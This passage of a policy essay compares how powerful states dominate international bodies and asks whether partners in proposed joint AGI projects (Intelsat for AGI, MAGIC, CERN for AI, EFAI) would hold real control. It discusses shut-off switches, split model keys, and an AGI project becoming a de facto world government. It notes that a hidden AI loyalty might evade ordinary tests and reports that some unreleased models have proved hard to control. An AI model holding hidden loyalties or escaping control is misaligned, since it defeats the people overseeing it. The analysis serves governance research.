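Judges are harder to lobby than executives, as Stone argues, and a state can also bring a case without the support of a board or secretariat, as Nicaragua did when it sued the United States. At the IMF, a proposal that Washington would dislike may never reach the directors. Giving each member one vote also limits the power of large contributors, since they get no more votes than small ones however much they pay.

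The pattern partly reflects what researchers can see. Courts publish their judgments, and lost votes usually become known. But if IMF staff quietly refused an American request, there might be no public record. Bodies with weighted voting may therefore have resisted their leading members more often than the known cases suggest.

Equal votes also produce many decisions that change nothing. The UN General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba more than 30 times since 1992, usually with few votes against, but the embargo remains. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The ECB's majority, by contrast, had real power because the ECB controls the supply of euros and every national central bank has to follow its decisions.

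Appointment rules help explain which bodies survived a conflict. The United States could empty the Appellate Body because appointing judges required its consent. Judges of the International Court of Justice need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the veto does not apply. EU leaders choose the ECB's executive board by a qualified majority that Germany cannot block alone. A leading state that dislikes the court or the bank has to leave, persuade others or put up with it.

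### The price of defiance

When a powerful state defies an international body, that does not always mean the body has failed. A government that is penalized for defiance has been constrained even if it gets what it wants, because the penalty may deter it next time. Suppose a government is considering five illegal tariffs worth $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion to it, and each would bring retaliation costing it $2.5 billion. It drops the first two and imposes the other three. The rules have prevented two tariffs and made the rest much less profitable, but someone who looked only at the three imposed would conclude that the rules had no effect.

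The two wars against Iraq are the best evidence for this argument. The Council authorised the 1991 war, and other countries paid about $54 billion of its $61 billion cost. It did not authorise the 2003 war, and the United States paid for nearly everything itself. Turkey's parliament also refused to let American troops invade from its territory, partly because there was no UN resolution. Stone argues more generally that the United States can use force more cheaply and effectively when it works through an international organisation.

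But not all of this cost came from defying the Council. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia paid much of the bill in 1991 because Iraq had invaded one and threatened the other. France and Germany opposed the second war on its merits and would have been unlikely to pay for it even if the Council had never met. To show that acting without the Council's approval raised the cost, one has to find governments, possibly including Turkey, that would have helped if the Council had approved the war.

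The same problem arises in trade. Bacchus (2026), in *World Trade Without the US*, argues that other countries are lowering barriers among themselves, signing new agreements and trading around American tariffs. Bacchus once chaired the Appellate Body and writes for the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, so he is not neutral, but the disadvantage to the United States that he describes is real. It results mostly from the tariffs themselves and would exist even if no panel had ruled on them. So far it has not led Washington to return to the old rules. In October 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called for reform of the principle that a country must offer all WTO members the same terms (IANS, *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO*, 2026).

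The argument also becomes empty if any unwelcome consequence counts as a constraint, since almost everything a government does draws some objection. The consequence has to be serious enough to change some decisions. The threatened retaliation over steel in 2003 probably was serious enough. The Nicaragua judgment embarrassed the United States but does not seem to have altered its policy.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

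A member also has to lose less by staying in a body than it would by leaving, and the United States has recently left many. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump gave notice that the country would withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN, including the convention under which countries negotiate on climate change.

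Few of these bodies had ruled against the United States. Trump complained that the WHO had mishandled the Covid-19 pandemic, was too close to China and charged the United States too much. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of whether states punish bodies for adverse decisions, but they do show that the administration saw little disadvantage in leaving. Stone wrote in 2011 that only the United States has attractive options for acting alone, and that most other countries need international organisations to achieve their important goals.

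The United States has stayed in the IMF, the World Bank and the Security Council, where it can veto important decisions, and in the WTO, which can no longer bind it. This fits the view that a leading state keeps the bodies it can influence or disable and leaves those where it has one vote among many. But the IMF and the Security Council also matter more to American policy than most of the 66 bodies it chose to leave, so the pattern does not prove that control was the reason.

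Unlike the Universal Postal Union in 2019, the WHO's remaining members did not offer the United States new terms. They adopted an agreement on pandemics in May 2025 without American participation. The WHO kept its independence, but it lost much of its capacity to act because its members had to cut the next two-year budget by about a fifth, even after agreeing to pay higher dues.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, has the longest experience of going against its strongest member. In October 2011 its members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, although American law would then require the United States to stop paying its dues, which were 22% of the budget. The United States stopped paying, and at the end of 2018 it left. The members did not reverse the vote, and in 2023 the United States rejoined, partly because American officials thought China had gained influence in its absence. In July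 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026, citing Palestine's admission as one reason.

Returning has also been easy. UNESCO's members readmitted the United States in 2023 on a promise to pay its arrears, and it soon joined the executive board. A state that can expect to return this easily risks much less by leaving than Germany would by giving up the euro.

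## Proposals for shared control of a joint AGI project

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a joint AGI project would have to give the United States a reason to join and to stay. The most detailed proposal, Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" (January 2026), does this by offering it a majority of the votes. The proposal is a rough note with a draft treaty attached. Forethought expected many of its specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to check.

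### Members and shares

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence under an arrangement called Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to producing advanced chips. Taiwan is at least as essential, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

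The other democracies would form a coalition to strengthen their bargaining position, then negotiate with the United States. Everyone else could join afterwards by buying equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. Half of that 10% would be split equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

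Members would invest and share profits in proportion to their equity. Votes would also be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would get none. Any government with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and no seat.

The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval.

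### Ordinary and major decisions

Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes. The United States would have at least 52%, so it could pass them even if every other member objected, and none could pass without its support.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders. Its four Five Eyes partners would not be enough, so it would also need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any four founders could block a major decision, so those four could do so if they stayed together.

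How much this protects the partners depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
- limits on the written principles that the AI must follow
- deploying a model or releasing its weights, the learned numbers that make it up
- deciding which countries are in good standing
- enforcing the treaty and amending it

The treaty's list of major decisions omits some important powers. The project can change the limit of 10²⁷ calculations and approve larger training runs by others, and a simple majority would be enough for both. The United States could approve a very large training run by an American company and refuse the same request from a German one. The imbalance would be considerable, even though the American company would still have to accept checks that its model could not automate much of AI research.

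Enforcement also requires a two-thirds vote, which works against the partners. If the United States broke the treaty, the other members could not reach two thirds without it. They could complain, withhold money or stop supplying chip-making equipment, but the project itself could not act.

### Shares that carry no votes

The American share of the votes could be larger than 52%. Any shares that companies buy from the 23% on offer carry no votes, and the draft treaty has no clause on whether the project should then recalculate everyone else's share of the votes. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members.

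The table assumes that companies buy the whole 23%.

| How the project counts votes | American share | Two thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|
| All equity counts towards the total | 52% | No |
| Companies' equity does not count | 52/77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Neither companies' equity nor the reserved 10% counts | 52/67, or 77.6% | Yes |

If all equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, or about 59 percent of the 25 points that other countries would hold. The eight other founders could supply enough votes if all of them agreed.

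If companies' equity doesn't count, the United States alone has just over two thirds of the votes. It would fall below two thirds if other governments bought more than one of the 23 points, or more than 11 if the reserved 10% doesn't count either. The treaty invites companies worth over $1 trillion to become members, and most companies of that size are American, so purchases by American firms could increase the American government's voting power.

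The same problem would arise at the start even if governments eventually bought the full 23%. The project would sell those shares in stages, and if unsold shares carry no votes, the American share of the vote would be highest in the first years, when the members would choose a developer and write the first version of the AI's principles. Early control mattered at Intelsat for a similar reason.

The United States would hold two thirds of the votes, so only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it, but that restraint would be substantial. By the Banzhaf index, the United States would have all of the power over ordinary decisions but only about 25% of the power over major ones, where each of the other founders would have about 9%.

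But the requirement for the founders' consent appears only in the proposal. Under the draft treaty, decisions need only two thirds of the votes, so a United States with 67.5% could make every decision alone, including amendments. This looks like an oversight, since Forethought wrote the treaty to spell out the proposal. The treaty could easily be changed to require the founders' consent and fix the American vote at 52% whatever companies buy.

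The draft treaty is also temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Renegotiation helped the Europeans at Intelsat, but Forethought acknowledges in its history of the organisation that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead in AI is growing. Its partners might be asking for better terms several years after AGI was developed.

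### Data centres and shut-off switches

A government that controls a joint project's computers may be able to get its way without winning a vote. Forethought worries most that the United States could take over the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. It therefore proposes putting half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

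If the United States seized everything on its own soil, it would have at most half of the project's computers, and its partners could switch those off. This makes a sudden takeover less attractive. These safeguards work less well against a takeover prepared in advance, because engineers with physical access to a data centre could disconnect the switch before anyone abroad knew there was a reason to use it. A switch built into the chips would be harder to remove, but it still would not affect data centres that American companies own outside the project.

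The proposal leaves open whether one founder could shut down the project alone. If so, each of the nine governments would have a veto over the whole project, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine systems to shut it down. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce both dangers but would also give a government more time to seize the computers.

The United States might refuse to give other governments such switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own. The effect would depend on how the founders divided the chips. If ownership followed equity, the eight partners would have about 22% of the founders' chips, and the United States would keep most of its computing power even if the partners destroyed all of theirs.

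### Splitting the model weights

The switches would not help if someone had already copied the model. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

Shamir's secret sharing is a standard cryptographic method for dividing a secret among several people so that only a large enough group of them can recover it. For example, three people can share the secret number 7 so that any two can recover it. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each person one point on it: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore its value at x = 0, which is 7. A single point lies on infinitely many lines, so it does not reveal the secret. Real systems use the same principle with slightly different arithmetic.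 To require six of nine founders, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice, the secret would probably be the key to the encrypted model weights, which is far smaller than the weights.

The Five Eyes countries would hold five of the nine pieces of the key, one fewer than needed to decrypt the file. Neither the American government nor a thief who stole the encrypted file from an American data centre could use it.

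Splitting the key protects a stored model better than a running one, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever operates the machines may then be able to copy the weights. This weakness matters because an AGI that the members had paid for would be in daily use. Chips that keep data encrypted outside a sealed area make copying harder, but the founders would have to trust the company that made the chips, and the leading designers are American.

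### Know-how and retraining

Neither the switches nor the split key would stop a country from training another model. Suppose the project takes three years and the final training run takes four months. By the end, the developer's staff know which methods worked and which failed. A government that had these people and enough chips would need to repeat only the last four months or so.

The project would own the models and the intellectual property, and members would have promised not to do large training runs elsewhere. That would make retraining illegal, but the partners would lack the votes to enforce the rule against the United States. The plan has no physical safeguard against retraining. Using several companies from different countries would spread the knowledge more widely but also create more chances for someone to steal it.

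The United States could also gain control through the AI's behaviour. Forethought wants the AI's principles to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. Checking that the developer has trained it that way is difficult, because a hidden loyalty might not show up in ordinary tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors in addition to normal government oversight, and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the people who manage that risk. It also recommends planning for stolen weights and "internal power grabs". The auditors would protect the smaller members of a joint project only if they reported to all the members and had full access to the training.

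The draft treaty includes the equal division of computing power and the loyalty rule, but not the switches or the split weights. Its wording would also allow a single partner to host the entire non-American half of the computing power.

### MAGIC: one permitted developer

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), relies more on a ban. Member states would jointly fund the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development. They would distribute the benefits equitably among themselves, whereas Forethought's proposal would pay members according to their investment and reserve a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing.

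The moratorium would make it unlawful for a member that left MAGIC to build its own AGI, or for a company to build one on its behalf. If this works as intended, it matters more than the voting rule, because a leading state could no longer credibly threaten to go it alone. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave enforcement to the signatories. Many of the largest data centres are in the United States, so American officials would be inspecting American companies, and the other members would have to rely on them or send their own inspectors.

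Some proposals add a worldwide cap on the computing power used in training and a "kill switch" to halt development or withdraw a model. The switch is meant for emergencies caused by AI. It might also help against a member that tried to take over the consortium, but only if that member's government did not control the switch.

### "CERN for AI"

The name of CERN, the physics laboratory, has become a label for very different AI plans. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Only some would build frontier models, while others would test other people's models or provide European researchers with computers. The essay argues that the most politically likely version is a new laboratory that would be two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they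 paused. It recommends pressing instead for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectors.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes one of the more ambitious versions, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI securely, safely and in the interest of the whole world. If the project also copied CERN's voting rule, the United States would have one vote. With nine members, that would be 11% of the votes, compared with 52% in Forethought's plan. The other members would be much better protected against American votes, but the United States would also have much more reason to stay out.

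*Building CERN for AI*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, avoids this problem by proposing a project that starts without the United States. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent boards of experts would advise the project, one on its mission and one on scaling and deployment, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The project would probably be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU law provides for research programmes.

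CFG also suggests different tiers of membership so that the project can expand without giving every newcomer sensitive technology. The tiers are sensible for security, but they could create an informal inequality like that between permanent and elected members of the Security Council. A country in a lower tier would find it hard to judge a decision about a model it was not allowed to examine.

Leaving out the United States prevents it from dominating the project from within, but it would still have influence because the project would probably need chips designed there. A large European member could also become the leading state, as Germany has sometimes been at CERN.

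*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar case for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that might otherwise have to depend on the United States or China. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Forethought also mentions an "Airbus for AGI", but as a project that other democracies could threaten to build if the United States refused to negotiate. The threat would work only if the United States believed that they could carry it out.

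### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed open global investment, a model in which private companies, rather than an intergovernmental project, would develop AGI. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies, which would operate under government safety rules and stronger corporate governance standards. Foreign shareholders would gain part of the profits and, through their votes, some influence over the companies.

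Bostrom's model would be easier to set up than a treaty organisation, because the companies already exist. It could also give foreign investors a majority, which Forethought's plan does not. If they held 60% of a company based in California, they could elect its board, but the US government could still restrict its exports, classify its research or take it over. The model doesn't depend on split weights or switches in foreign hands. Its main protection against such interference is property law, backed by the harm that a seizure would do to a country's reputation among investors. A government that expected AGI to make it far more powerful might not care much about that reputation.

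Rich countries could buy far more shares than poor ones. Forethought's proposal to set aside 10% for countries in good standing would give something to governments that could not afford to invest.

### The European laboratory of December 2026

Most governments that have made joint proposals on advanced AI have asked for oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Neither measure involves governments building a model together.

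On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They aim to work on frontier models and depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, and expect the laboratory to open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). At the Paris summit where leaders discussed these plans, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

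EFAI is closer to the European "CERN for AI" plans than to Intelsat for AGI, and its budget is small. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised it €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper reports total initial funding of over €1 billion. By comparison, Forethought expects a single leading training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

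The seven governments have not yet decided what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Their contributions could matter as much as any formal voting rule, because a laboratory that relied on one country's supercomputers would have to take that country's wishes seriously. Germany, Italy and Finland already have some of Europe's largest public supercomputers.

Private partners may also gain much of the control. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* discusses a similar European plan for a public-private non-profit, which would hand over its most promising ventures once "private capital can take over". If EFAI does the same, governments will share control of the research, but the companies that grow out of it will be controlled by their owners.

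## Whether shared control of a joint AGI project would be nominal

Most plans for a joint AGI project give the weaker members some formal rights over it. Those rights would be nominal if one member could still get its way whenever it cared enough. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Leading states override shared control when the stakes are high and they could do well alone.
2. In an AGI project, the stakes would be high most of the time.
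3. The country that hosts the companies, staff and data centres could do well alone, and more easily as the system neared completion.
4. The other members could not make an override costly enough to prevent it.

If all four are true, the partners' control would fail when it mattered, even if such moments were rare. If they were common, the partners would also lose the larger say in ordinary times that, in Stone's account, compensates weaker members for accepting overrides.

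### The record of constraint

Leading states do not always override multilateral institutions. President Bush lifted his steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them, and the Bundesbank bought bonds even though its president had opposed the purchases. Other large members also supported the American position in several of its well-known victories at the IMF, so those cases are weak evidence that the United States imposed its will.

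But the states that gave way either had little at stake or had no good alternative. The steel industry had largely recovered by the time Bush gave way, and Germany could not easily leave the euro. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when its government cared a great deal about the outcome and could act without the Security Council's approval. The premise therefore holds as a tendency, though only a few clear cases support it. For an AGI project, the question is whether the host could act alone, like the United States in 2003, or would find it hard to leave, like Germany in the euro.

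### How much of the work would be routine

A joint project would make many decisions that no government would risk a crisis over, such as how to divide the budget, which safety tests to use and which hospitals or companies get access first. Partners could influence these decisions, and the effects would add up. A country that won a data centre or a place on the testing team early on would have something to bargain with later.

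In Forethought's plan, however, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, with 52% of the votes. The partners' protections cover major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights. This is nearly the reverse of Stone's bargain, since the formal rules would give the leading state control of ordinary business, and the partners would depend on those rules being followed in an emergency.

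A routine decision can also quickly become a matter of national security. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, all already known.

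Before the order, access to Fable was an ordinary commercial matter. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order reportedly applied even to America's Five Eyes partners and to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*).

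The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach "volatile". That is a bad sign for a bargain that depends on long periods without emergencies, although three weeks of emergency in a year would still leave most of the year normal.

The speed of AI progress would mostly determine how often the stakes are high. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which little happens when someone first builds AGI, because bottlenecks slow further progress and competitors soon catch up. A joint project could then have years of ordinary business, and Stone's bargain might work about as well as it does at the IMF. If AI improved very quickly instead, there might be hardly any ordinary business once the system could do most of its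 own research.

### The host's outside option

American companies develop the most powerful models, and their public products understate their lead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic had already disclosed in August that it did not plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026).

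This makes it hard for a partner to know when to use its leverage. A government that sees only released products will underestimate how close the host is to managing without its help, and may act too late.

Having good testers does not guarantee a government access to new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations had access (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic reportedly made this choice itself, so the episode is weak evidence of what the American government would do. But it shows that allied governments depend on access they have no right to. Members of a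 joint project could write such a right into the treaty.

The US government and the companies have been fighting for most of the year, so the claim that "the United States could do well alone" is also wrong to treat them as one actor. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused Pentagon terms allowing any lawful use because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company went to court.

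The host government can cut off a company's foreign users within hours. Making unwilling researchers build a system would be much harder, since they could resign. A sudden takeover is therefore less attractive than it would seem from the location of the data centres. But the government would not need everyone to cooperate, and it would need fewer people once most of the work was done.

### Chips, memory and researchers

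The host would also need supplies from abroad. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that these chips need. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* lists Germany and Japan as also crucial to the supply chain, and argues that export controls on frontier AI will not work without such partners.

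An embargo would stop new chips from arriving but would not disable those already installed. Suppose the host has 10 million chips and expects 10 million more over the next year, at a steady rate. An embargo on the first day would leave it with half the chips it had planned on. An embargo with two months to go would reduce the planned total by only about 8%. Forethought accepts that American dependence could fade once the country owned enough chips to develop AGI or built up a domestic industry.

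Some partners would also find their leverage awkward to use. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, so the Netherlands could not cut off American AI companies without also hurting Taiwan and every other customer. The light source in ASML's best machines comes from California, and the US government could block its export in return. South Korea has more direct leverage through memory chips because it could stop sales to particular buyers, though the American company Micron also makes them.

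Partners could also forbid their citizens to work on American projects, one of the possible threats Forethought lists. Many of the best researchers are foreign, so this could do serious damage. The June directive already risked driving some foreign researchers away. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Kahn, expected it to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. But as AI takes over more of the research, losing foreign staff will matter less.

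The partners' leverage over chips and staff would be greatest while the project was being built, when the host had the least reason to break the agreement, and weakest near the end.

### What an override would cost the host

The June cut-off gives a rough idea of how allies react when Washington acts alone. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. European governments also took more interest in developing their own AI.

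But in late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. The Europeans had committed to cooperating on the supplies that might have given them leverage. It is unclear how much their objections helped end the restrictions, since Anthropic had also strengthened Fable's safeguards.

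This probably understates what partners would do in a real AGI crisis, because the cut-off was short and few governments thought it would decide their future. Forethought argues that governments that feared losing all their power would consider much more extreme steps, such as supplying China instead, launching cyberattacks or even bombing data centres. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the partners would be asking for so little. That may be true when the United States is deciding whether to join, but the argument is less convincing later, when the United States might have to give up sole control of superintelligence to keep its promise.

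A threat also has to be credible. If a penalty would do 10 units of harm to the host, and the host sees an even chance that the partners will impose it, the threat deters only overrides worth less than 5 units to the host. The partners would have good reasons to hesitate, because shutting down the project would destroy their own investment and might give China the lead.

Shut-off rights could be more credible if engineers built the data centres to stop unless they regularly received signed messages from at least six of the nine founders. Any four founders could then halt the project by withholding their messages, but no single government could. Withholding messages is also politically easier than ordering an attack. The host's engineers might eventually get around the mechanism, but they would need time, and the other founders might notice.

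The partners' threat to withdraw would work as long as the project needed their money. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would sell part of its equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so investors who distrusted the host could refuse to buy more. They would lose this leverage once they had paid for the last run.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

Much of the evidence on informal dominance comes from lending, where members repeatedly make similar decisions and can correct some mistakes. The IMF can withhold the next instalment of a loan, or change its rules after a bad experience, as it did after lending to Greece. A leading state that gets its way on one loan will still want the other members' help with the next, so it has a reason to show restraint.

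A decisive technology might not allow a second round. Forethought describes how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government:

1. The project's board has the final say over the principles that the AI follows, and so over what the AI does.
2. The AI speeds up research until it produces superintelligence.
3. The project gains such a large lead that it could disarm other countries or stop them from developing superintelligence of their own.

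Forethought calls this speculative. It would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid progress lasted and how much the project could do without outside suppliers. The project's reliance on outside suppliers also determines the partners' leverage, so shared control would be weakest in the scenario where it matters most.

Whether a host gains by overriding its partners depends partly on how long it expects to need them. Suppose their cooperation is worth 1 a year to the host, and an override would gain it 6 but end the cooperation for good. The host would lose by overriding them if it expected to need them for ten more years, but gain if it expected to need them for only two. The partners can work this out in advance, so they may hold back money or staff well before the host stops needing them, which gives it less reason to keep its side of the agreement.

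The irreversibility could also make partners more willing to resist, since they would have far more reason to oppose an override they could never undo. Weaker members have tolerated overrides at the IMF partly because each one did them limited harm, so their past tolerance may be a poor guide. Intelsat and the space station are closer to an AGI project in some ways, but no member could have used either to dominate the rest, and nobody has observed how leading states or their partners behave when that is possible.

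### Comparison with one country's laboratory

If an American laboratory reached AGI first under sole American control, other governments would have no votes in the project and no right to inspect it. Even weak rights in a joint project might be better than having none.

Forethought argues for sharing control based on how many people would be represented. Moving from one person in charge to governments representing a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million. Including all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about another 80. But this assumes that the alternative is one-person rule. In a democracy, elected politicians and courts might keep control of a national project, and then adding allies would bring a much smaller gain. There would be little gain if the allies' votes did not affect important decisions.

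A joint project could have other advantages even if the partners' control was nominal. By pooling money and chips, it might get further ahead of its competitors and have more time to pause if the AI became dangerous. Mills's sources say that the strongest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests, so the extra time could be very valuable. The host would have its own reasons to use that time, whatever its partners thought. But protecting the partners from the host, and making sure that it pays them their share of the profits, requires rights that the host cannot set aside.

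A joint project could also be slower and more bureaucratic than a national one, and its secrets would be harder to protect with more governments involved. Forethought itself lists both disadvantages. They would apply even if the partners had no real power, since officials who cannot stop a decision can still leak it or delay the paperwork.

Whether a joint project is safer than a national one depends on how it changes the host's behaviour as well as on whether partners can stop the host. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host of a national project would use AGI to seize lasting control over other countries. If partners in a joint project could stop a quarter of such attempts, the risk would fall to 15%. But a joint project might also leave the host with fewer rivals and so make an attempt more likely. If the chance of an attempt rose to 25%, the risk would be almost 19%. If it rose above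 about 27%, the joint project would be more dangerous than the national one. These numbers are invented, and with the real ones either project could easily be the more dangerous.

### What partners gain and give up

Information is the most useful thing weak rights could provide. Partners with staff inside the project would see unreleased models and learn how close it was to AGI while they still had some leverage. In response to the June cut-off, the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A right to inspect a laboratory could also be breached, but a sudden refusal would be a warning to partners.

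Even if split keys and shut-off switches could not prevent a takeover, they might delay it. A delay of only a few weeks could still give other governments time to negotiate and opponents inside the host country time to organise.

A treaty would also make defection more public. In June, most allied users had only commercial agreements with Anthropic. If a treaty had guaranteed their governments access, the same letter would have openly breached it, and members of Congress might have objected. This publicity could keep the leading state from overriding its partners on small matters, but embarrassment seems very unlikely to stop a government that expects to gain control of superintelligence.

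Partners could come to rely too much on these benefits. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments have decided to work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't". Governments with seats on a joint project's board might see less need to build alternatives, and would then have few if the host shut them out.

The partners' participation would also strengthen the host. Forethought expects an international project to attract talented people, including Americans, who would be reluctant to work for a purely national one. If the host later pushed the partners aside, it could keep much of what those people had built. Allied governments would have spent years telling their citizens that the project was under shared control, which could make an early, partial takeover easier to excuse.

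The greatest drawback may be the loss of rival projects, since members would promise not to train frontier models of their own. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising development is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. Forethought's later note tentatively favours an international project. The two positions are compatible if the partners have real control, but the argument against centralising applies fully if their control is nominal.

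Countries outside a project can check it by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment. Forethought notes that such a threat becomes less likely once the project includes the whole supply chain. By joining, the partners would give up much of this leverage in exchange for rights within the project. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would lose a lot by this, while New Zealand would not.

The order in which members take on their obligations therefore matters a great deal. Partners that stopped their own training before the inspectors, split keys and switches were working would depend on the host's goodwill until they were. Forethought's draft treaty limits outside training but doesn't include the keys or the switches, so countries that signed it as written would be in that position.
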